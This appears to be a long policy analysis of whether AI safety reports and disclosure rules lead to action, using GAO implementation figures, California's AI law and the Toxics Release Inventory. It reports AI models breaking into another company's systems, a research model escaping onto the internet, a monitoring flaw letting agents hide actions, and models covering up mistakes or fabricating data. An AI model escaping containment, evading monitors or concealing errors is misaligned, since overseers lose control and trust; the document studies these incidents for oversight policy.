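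A company could do something similar on a smaller scale. A bad result could automatically stop the work and require a decision within, say, 48 hours, but leave the decision itself open. People couldn't ignore the result, and the board could still overrule a faulty measurement if it wrote down why.

### Four ways to count

An organisation with decision records can calculate how often it acts on findings, but the result depends heavily on what it counts. Suppose a safety report makes 20 recommendations. Managers accept 15 and report that ten are complete, and a checker has verified six. The managers recorded a good reason for not accepting three of the other five.

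| What counts as acted on | Number | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made a decision and gave a reason | 18 | 90% |
| Managers accepted the recommendation | 15 | 75% |
| The owner reported the work complete | 10 | 50% |
| A checker verified the work | 6 | 30% |

All four rates are correct, and a company could publish any of them. It could also use completed work as the denominator and report that 60% had passed verification (6 of 10). Of these figures, the 90% best measures whether anyone considered the findings, and the 30% best measures whether the model is safer.

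A low verification rate may only mean that the checker is behind. If the checker had examined seven of the ten completed items and passed six, the three unexamined items could still raise the rate to 45%. A rate that counts all recommendations equally can also mislead. If four of the 20 concerned serious dangers and only one of those had been verified, the rate for serious findings would be 25%. The most useful figures to publish would be the four counts, given separately for serious findings, and the age of the oldest serious finding still open.

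### What the Government Accountability Office counts

No comparable figures for AI safety reports appear to be public. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tracked its recommendations for decades, and its figures show how much the counting rule matters.

The most favorable of these rates is 77%, the share of GAO's recommendations from five years earlier that federal agencies had implemented by January 2026 (Legis1, 2026). Five years is a reasonable time to allow for rebuilding a government computer system, but it would be too long to be useful for most AI safety findings, because the developer would probably have retired the model well before then.

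GAO also reports 77% for its work on overlapping and duplicated federal programmes, but this is a different measure. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) counts 1,662 of 2,148 recommendations since 2011 as fully or partially addressed. Without the 124 that were only partially addressed, the share falls to 72%. The total also includes recent recommendations that agencies have had little time to carry out.

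GAO (2026) reports that it has made over 1,150 recommendations to Congress since 2000, of which nearly 80% have closed and 277 were still open in April 2026. "Closed" is a looser standard than "implemented", because GAO also closes recommendations that are no longer valid. For example, the Department of Homeland Security had 39 priority recommendations from GAO in May 2025. HSToday (2026) reports that by July 2026 the department had implemented five and GAO had closed another two as no longer valid, so the implementation rate was 13% and the closure rate 18%. GAO then added seven new recommendations, which brought the total back to 39, so comparing only the two totals would not reveal any of these changes.

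The department's 13% isn't directly comparable with the government-wide 77%, because the department had a little over a year and the 77% covers five years. If agencies implemented a constant share of the remaining recommendations each year, they would need to implement about 25% a year to reach 77% in five years (1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 0.76). The department is still behind that pace, but GAO chooses priority recommendations for their importance, and they may well be harder than average to implement.

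Annual totals are even easier to misuse. In its results for the 2026 fiscal year, GAO reported 1,173 new recommendations and 1,296 improvements to government operations. Dividing the improvements by the new recommendations gives an impossible action rate of 110%, because many of the improvements must have come from earlier years' recommendations.

GAO also rules on disputes over federal contracts. The National Law Review's *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report* (2026) explains that GAO upheld 43 of the 412 protests it decided on their merits, or 10%. But protesters got some form of relief in 50% of cases, mostly because the agency corrected the problem before GAO ruled. A count of an AI regulator's formal orders could mislead in the same way, making the regulator look idle if developers fixed most faults as soon as officials asked about them. The contracting agencies don't have to report why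 they took corrective action, so the 50% figure doesn't show how often the protest itself persuaded them.

### Why people read a finding and do nothing

GAO has four priority recommendations for NASA, on cybersecurity, contracting and the costs of the Artemis Moon programme, so NASA officials have little excuse for not knowing what it wants. Legis1 reports that NASA made no progress on any of the four in a year, although GAO said that acting on them could save millions of dollars. Better briefings would probably not have helped much, because the recommendations were already few, specific and addressed to the right organisation.

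Cost is one likely reason for this kind of inaction, because the organisation that pays for a fix is often not the one that benefits. A developer that delays a model loses sales straight away, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. If a report recommends a fix without giving its price, a busy executive may overestimate it. The writer should estimate the cost of acting and the losses that waiting could cause, even if only roughly.

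Authority can also be so divided that each reader reasonably expects someone else to act. In California, four bodies split the work of receiving incident reports, suing over missing ones, setting up outside verification and changing the law. All four could read the same finding, agree with it and do nothing. Naming one owner in the decision record helps, but only if the owner has the power to do the work or can take it to someone who does.

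Sometimes a finding reaches the right person too late, as when news of the Medicare breach wasn't passed on until a scheduled meeting. An owner who can't solve a problem needs a rule for whom to tell and by when, and the rule should apply even if the owner isn't yet sure how serious the problem is.

Without a deadline, an organisation can put off acting on a finding indefinitely without anyone having to refuse it. ASIC found that one board had left a risk outside the board's own limit for 30 months. The board could keep discussing the risk without ever deciding that this was acceptable. A deadline works best with a default, such as "the run does not start", because then delay also causes problems for the people responsible for it.

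Decision records can help an auditor tell these causes apart. If managers keep accepting findings but never budget for them, cost is probably the obstacle. If the owner changes every few months, nobody may have clear authority. If the same item appears in six sets of minutes with no date beside it, setting a deadline is the obvious first step.

### What prompted the decisions of 2026

Developers and governments made several large decisions about AI safety in the second half of 2026. It's hard to tell whether safety reports caused any of them, because incidents, news coverage and political pressure all came within a few months.

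| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test |
| 18 August | OpenAI's first pause in training becomes public |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the intrusion |
| 18 September | California's Governor, Gavin Newsom, orders recommendations for stronger AI laws |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gets onto the internet during training |
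| 25 September | OpenAI discloses this, and a second pause follows |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 18 November | Newsom announces the recommendations |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the first pause, in August, to an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment, presumably in the Hugging Face intrusion. METR published its report eight days after the pause, so the published report can't have prompted it, though OpenAI may have seen some of the findings in advance. OpenAI's own investigation is a more plausible cause. So is outside pressure, since California legislators had questioned officials about the intrusion at a public hearing on 10 August.

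OpenAI has not said when someone there first proposed the pause. That date, and the reason the person gave, would be the best evidence of what led to it. If the proposal came in the days after the company identified its own models as the intruders, that would suggest the incident was enough. If it cited a particular weakness found by investigators, that would suggest their report mattered. If nobody proposed a pause until the week of the hearing, pressure would be the better explanation.

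The incident itself is the most likely cause of OpenAI's second pause, in September, which covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. OpenAI announced the pause in connection with an escape that the public hadn't known about, so news coverage of that escape can't have come first. Coverage of the earlier incidents may still have made OpenAI less willing to carry on. An internal alert played a part, since OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape, but an automatic alert that reaches an engineer within minutes is very different from a safety report that reaches a director.

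OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the escape. It had cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. This is a much better test for closure than "patch installed", but OpenAI ran it on itself. On 22 October, METR and the research group Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, and that the reviewers had not verified this. A decision record would list those fixes as reported complete but not yet verified.

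GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of test results apparently stopping a release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. OpenAI's stated reason matches the test results. OpenAI also shelved the model a day before its annual developer conference, when a company is less likely to give up a product launch just for appearances.

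The case has weaknesses as evidence. The press articles all draw on one Wall Street Journal report, which relied on OpenAI's account of its own reasons. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, points out that OpenAI was under scrutiny over its models' conduct and that its chief executive had just joined calls for slower development. Releasing a model known to be more deceptive would have been embarrassing that month, regardless of what the tests normally required. The escape on 20 September, which involved a different model, may also have made managers more cautious.

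Three documents would help to separate these explanations: any pass mark OpenAI set before the tests, the dated results, and the memo recommending that the company shelve the model. If the memo came before 20 September and compared the results with an existing pass mark, the tests were probably decisive. If OpenAI releases a model with equally bad scores once public attention has moved on, pressure probably mattered more than the tests did. It would also help to know whether senior managers read a written report or only heard the results in a meeting.

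**California's recommendations.** Newsom started the process with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites as reasons AI agents that hacked other companies, apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, calls from industry leaders for stricter rules, and the lack of federal action. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess several changes to the law, including a definition of reportable incidents "covering recently reported incidents". Nobody could have drafted that wording before the incidents happened, so they very likely shaped the order.

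But Newsom's stated reasons were also a political argument. He used his announcement to attack President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, and CalMatters notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president. The incidents explain what he asked for, though he may have acted so quickly and publicly for political reasons.

The state's formal incident-reporting system probably played little part in this, at least for the Hugging Face intrusion. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into and government evaluators, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Some of their reports were very informative, but developers did not write them to meet a legal duty to the state.

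The state's November recommendations call for wider incident reporting, and an outsider could easily but wrongly credit the idea to GovAI's brief. The brief recommends reporting near misses, covering incidents during training and testing, and following up to make sure developers carry out their fixes. But GovAI published it on 18 September, the day Newsom signed an order that already asked for a wider definition, and OpenAI had proposed changes to SB 53 in August. The brief could still have influenced the details, and a citation in the agency's drafts would be decent evidence that it did.

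An idea that appears in a final report but not in the original request is a better clue to the writers' influence. Newsom's order did not mention AI systems that design their own successors. By November the agency was recommending that the state have the power to cap the development and use of such systems, and CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Somebody must have raised the subject in those two months, possibly the four outside experts, Cal OES, the press or the companies.

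Cal OES is the most interesting possibility because it receives developers' confidential summaries of their internal use, where the state would expect to find evidence of AI automating AI research. If an official had read one and told the agency, that would be a rare example of a confidential safety report changing policy. No public evidence suggests that this happened. Cal OES could check its access records and its correspondence with the agency, then publish the answer without revealing what any company had written.

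There is stronger evidence that an earlier report changed the law. According to the order, SB 53 built on recommendations from experts Newsom convened in 2024, who published their report in June 2025, a few months before he signed the law. The experts also concluded that the industry needed independent outside evaluation, but Newsom didn't sign the law on independent verifiers until September 2026, after the summer's incidents. The incidents may be why that recommendation became law. An investigator could check by comparing the bill's text and support before and after July, since a bill that already had the votes in June didn't need the incidents to pass.

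Most of the November recommendations are still at an early stage. They would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, license the auditors who test models and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. None of these changes is binding until the Legislature passes it, and members could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the Governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The Government Operations Agency dated its report 16 November, the day it was due.

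## What a report can do when its addressee does not read it

A safety report could be worth writing even if no director, minister or regulator opens it. Evaluators may run a test because they have to report the result, and executives may check a claim because a false one could bring a fine. A researcher or journalist may read the report and pass the findings on, and years later an investigator may use it to prove what the company knew. If these effects are large, the share of addressees who read a report is a poor measure of its value.

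### Writing and signing

Having to produce and publish information may lead a company to assess itself, as the legal scholar Eric Orts argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. One of his examples is mandatory greenhouse-gas reporting, which requires a company to work out its emissions before reporting them. Similarly, someone compiling a Model Report for the AI Office has to collect every relevant evaluation result, and may discover that nobody tested the final version of the model.

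Writing a report doesn't always prompt useful new tests. A company may write up only the tests it would have run anyway, or add an easy one to fill an empty section. Dated drafts would help show which happened. If a drafter noticed a missing test on 3 March, and evaluators ran it on 10 March and found a fault, writing the report led to the discovery. An auditor could count how many tests staff first requested during drafting, and how many of those led to a change in a safeguard or a release date. No developer seems to have published such a count.

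A candid report can also do little to change how a company behaves. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, including the GPT-6 Astra system card. When he resigned in autumn 2026, he said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Robinson is only one former employee, and OpenAI might have been less careful without the reports. But few people were better placed to see what writing them changed, and he evidently didn't think it was enough.

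### Penalties and records

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about whether they do. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough for the law to cover. If executives thought the state had a 10% chance of catching and successfully suing them, the expected fine for one false statement would be at most $100,000, and delaying a launch could easily cost more. Companies also risk bad publicity and fines for repeated violations, so the law may deter more than this calculation suggests.

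Orts cites company accounts as a case where penalties and outside checks probably help. He thinks that requiring accountants to certify the accounts reduces fraud but doesn't eliminate it, and that investors and governments can sue over lies. For safety reports, the best evidence of a similar effect would be random checks that found fewer false claims after a penalty was introduced, since a lack of prosecutions would be as hard to interpret as an empty incident log.

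A report can also record a company's position on a given date. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI released Astra despite the loss of reliable monitoring, treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and committed not to accept any further loss. If a later model's reasoning is even harder to monitor, an investigator can hold OpenAI to that commitment even if no official read it at the time. The shareholder in the Blue Bell case used old internal documents in much the same way. A complaint or judgment that quoted a safety report to prove what a company knew would be good evidence that the report had mattered.

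Both effects still depend on someone reading the report. A fine deters false claims only if the company thinks someone may notice them, and a record helps investigators only if they read it.

### Readers who pass a report on

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is the clearest recent example of an outsider finding a possible contradiction. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the model's system card with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

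OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework requires such models to have safeguards against an AI deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had stated this interpretation in the system card, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said indirect tests and expert judgement showed that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the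 release.

The group therefore got a public explanation within about a week, and could hardly have got one if either document had been confidential. But the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public. The case is good evidence that outsiders read system cards closely, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

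Officials responded more visibly to the Hugging Face intrusion. In a multistate letter to OpenAI dated 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. The letter cites articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. Press coverage can evidently prompt officials to act, but these articles reported on an incident, so the letter is little evidence of whether coverage of a safety report could do the same.

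Findings can also change as people pass them on. The study of never-downloaded World Bank reports became widely known after an economist with 40 Twitter followers posted two of its figures. According to the World Bank, a user with about 2,600 followers reposted them with a less favourable comment, then a popular economics blog picked them up, followed by the Washington Post's blog and the Sydney Morning Herald. The study soon had more than 850 downloads.

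The economist later warned that the figures might mislead, but a striking number is easier to repeat than the reason to doubt it. An investigator should therefore check articles and posts for missing caveats, as they would a minister's submission.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think legislators rely far too much on requiring companies to disclose information. In their draft article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred statutes requiring disclosure in just three American states. They reviewed research on loans, medical consent and contracts, and concluded that these disclosures generally fail to improve people's decisions.

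*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) also explains why disclosure documents grow. A short disclosure may work because it is simple, but it can't cover the next scandal, so legislators add to it. In one example, an American agency redesigned a mortgage form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests. But real borrowers received it among at least 50 forms, easily more than 100 pages in total, and no single agency had the power to cut the pile. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture, because each new rule uses up a little more of it.

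AI developers could soon produce a similar pile. Suppose a company launches four advanced models a year, has signed the EU Code and follows a policy like Anthropic's. It would write four system cards, four Model Reports, four summaries for California and two to four company-wide risk reports. That makes 14 to 16 documents a year, not counting updates, incident reports or filings in other states. The company's safety staff have to write all of them, even though no single official has to read them all. If the same evaluators spend weeks rearranging one set of results for different recipients, they have less time for testing.

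The most serious criticism of disclosure is that it can replace firmer rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term, often because the company hid it. A company that handed over the required form can argue that it hid nothing, even if nobody could have understood the form. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may also feel they have solved the problem.

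California's recent history seems at first to fit this argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Governor Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release, then signed SB 53, a transparency law, in 2025. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company chooses its own safety plan and then has to be honest about following it.

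But the testing bill had already been vetoed when SB 53 passed, so the disclosure law can't have caused the veto. By November 2026 the state was also recommending mandatory independent testing. SB 53 may have delayed stricter rules by making the problem look solved, or it may have made them easier to pass. The critique would be stronger if legislators opposed the new proposals by arguing that companies already publish reports.

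The critique fits regulators less well than consumers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly studied people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient deciding on surgery, and accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. AI Office staff who read several Model Reports a year should get better at reading them. Directors are somewhere in between, since they are used to long papers but usually know much less about AI.

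Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. A business can give those readers better terms and leave the rest with the bad ones. The cable company Comcast, for example, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration, but only if they found the clause and replied within 30 days. This objection is weak for catastrophic AI risks, because a developer can't protect only the people who read its report closely. If the Midas Project gets a safeguard added to a model, everyone benefits.

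Their other doubt about intermediaries is harder to dismiss. They argue that consumer watchdogs can get information even when no one is legally required to disclose it, and often rely on their own tests anyway. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they can't test one that exists only inside a company or read its internal logs. Some of the most important information therefore has to come from the developer, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

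### What the Toxics Release Inventory changed

The Toxics Release Inventory has a much better reputation as a disclosure scheme than mortgage forms. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories above a certain size must report their yearly releases of each listed chemical to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. Bui (2005) notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

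Publishing the data did attract readers who passed it on to others. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the first release, in June 1989, and found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. This was a good sign for a scheme that relies on public pressure, but researchers still disagree about how much of the reported fall in pollution was real and how much of it the scheme caused.

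| Question | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Did factories change what they did? | Changes in operations and production explained over 90% of reductions at plants with large changes | The survey was by telephone, and a factory that makes less also pollutes less |
| Did pollution in the air fall too? | EPA monitors did not always show drops to match the reported ones | The mismatch doesn't mean that every fall was false |
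| Were some figures wrong? | Lead and nitric acid figures had suspicious patterns of digits | Only these two chemicals failed the test |
| Did disclosure cause the fall? | Releases from oil refineries fell with ordinary pollution control | Refineries may differ from other factories |

The 90% figure comes from Natan and Miller's *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), as summarised in Currie and Schmieder's *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (2008). The comparison with monitors comes from de Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). *Assessing the Accuracy* also checks the reported figures against Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. About 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Made-up or guessed figures often don't follow this pattern,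 and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow it.

Currie and Schmieder found indirect evidence that the reports at least partly reflected real pollution. In large American counties, babies tended to be less healthy when reported air releases were higher. The association was stronger for chemicals thought to harm development than for other toxic chemicals, and for gases escaping near the ground than for those leaving through tall stacks. This pattern would be unlikely if the companies had mostly invented their figures.

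Bui concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the fall but was not the only cause. Toxic releases fell as refineries spent more on controlling non-toxic air pollutants, which the government already regulated. Releases were also lower in states with stricter rules on toxic chemicals. Earlier studies had found that heavy polluters' share prices dropped when the data came out, but Bui argued that their estimates of uncertainty were wrong because they didn't account for every company's figures coming out on the same day. After correcting for this, she found no significant drop in petroleum companies' share prices.

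She thought disclosure had most likely worked through state and local governments, which used the figures to tighten their rules. If she is right, the best-known success of public disclosure owed much of its effect to officials who read the data and had the power to act on it.

Enforcement may also have helped. Currie and Schmieder report that in the first five years the EPA carried out more than 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities for failing to report. The fine could reach $27,500 per violation per day, so a factory that did not report could owe more than SB 53's $1 million maximum by the 37th day.

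Bad data can still mislead careful readers. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland. Nobody else had reported on it, though the figures were public on the EPA's website. The hot spot turned out not to exist. The figures came from an inventory that relies on what polluters report about themselves, so official publication doesn't guarantee that they are right.

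### A comparable figure for AI

The inventory's readers could rank factories because every factory reported the same quantity in the same unit. AI safety reports consist mostly of arguments and test results that differ from one company to the next, so a journalist can't easily tell which developer did worse that year.

Incident counts are the closest thing to a common measure, but so far outsiders have received examples instead of totals. In September 2026 OpenAI published six incidents under a new framework for reporting models that act against human intentions, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). The models had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got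 past monitors and other limits. Most of the results were not public.

The larger number is less alarming than it sounds, because the companies deliberately provoke such behaviour in tests and nobody knows of any tangible harm from it. But six examples can't show whether incidents are becoming more common or more serious. Developers could publish the number of unauthorised actions per million agent tasks, grouped by severity under a shared definition, without describing any flaw an attacker could use.

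A company could then lower its figure by monitoring less. An outside evaluator could guard against this by planting incidents and seeing how many the company finds. If the company caught 80 of 100 planted incidents and reported 400 real ones, the true total would be about 500 (400 ÷ 0.8), assuming the real incidents were as easy to detect as the planted ones.

### Public cards and confidential filings

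A confidential report has fewer other readers who might act on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report contains one serious error. Each of three officials would have a 20% chance of spotting it if they read the report, and each of 100 outside readers would have a 2% chance. The table gives the chance that at least one person notices.

| Officials who read the report | Public report | Confidential report |
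|---|---|---|
| Three | 93% | 49% |
| One | 89% | 20% |
| None | 87% | 0% |

If no official reads the report, the chance of catching the error falls by only six percentage points when the report is public, but from about half to zero when it is confidential. The table probably overstates the chance of catching the error with a public report, since many outsiders read the same few pages and miss the same things. An outsider who spots the error also has to get an official's attention.

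Regulators who can't read everything should therefore start with confidential filings, such as California's summaries of internal use. Outsiders can't check these summaries against anything, and legislators may never see them. A false statement in one would probably be discovered only if an official read it closely, an employee reported it, or something went wrong.

### Less candid reports

The pressures that make a company write carefully can also make it write less. OpenAI's admission that it couldn't definitively measure long-range autonomy was useful to readers, but it also supported the Midas Project's case. A lawyer who followed that dispute might advise leaving such an admission out of the next system card. Because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, saying it "may consider" a pause is much safer for a company than promising one.

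A company can also keep to the rules while disclosing little. Martino Lena argues that the EU Code leaves providers to decide much of what counts as relevant and how fully to justify it. Companies haven't reliably made up for this by disclosing more voluntarily. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters reported that only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford group regularly reported incidents, and that the companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year.

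Publicity can also encourage companies to emphasise danger. The Next Web cites a Business Insider journalist's cynical reading of OpenAI's August announcements, that they let the company advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A report that makes a model sound frighteningly capable could mislead a reader who assumes that developers always play down danger.

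Companies would have less reason to fear admitting uncertainty if legislators treated honest mistakes more leniently than hidden results. A developer that disclosed a weak test and drew the wrong conclusion from it might only have to correct the report, while one that left out a failed test it knew about would pay a fine. However, courts would sometimes struggle to establish what a company knew.

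Confidentiality may also make people more willing to write down bad news, which is the best argument for keeping some reports private. A regulator that has both a public system card and a confidential report on the same model can test this by listing every finding that appears only in the confidential report and asking the company why. The company has an obvious reason to keep details of an unfixed security flaw confidential, but a failed test that wouldn't help an attacker probably belongs in the public card too.
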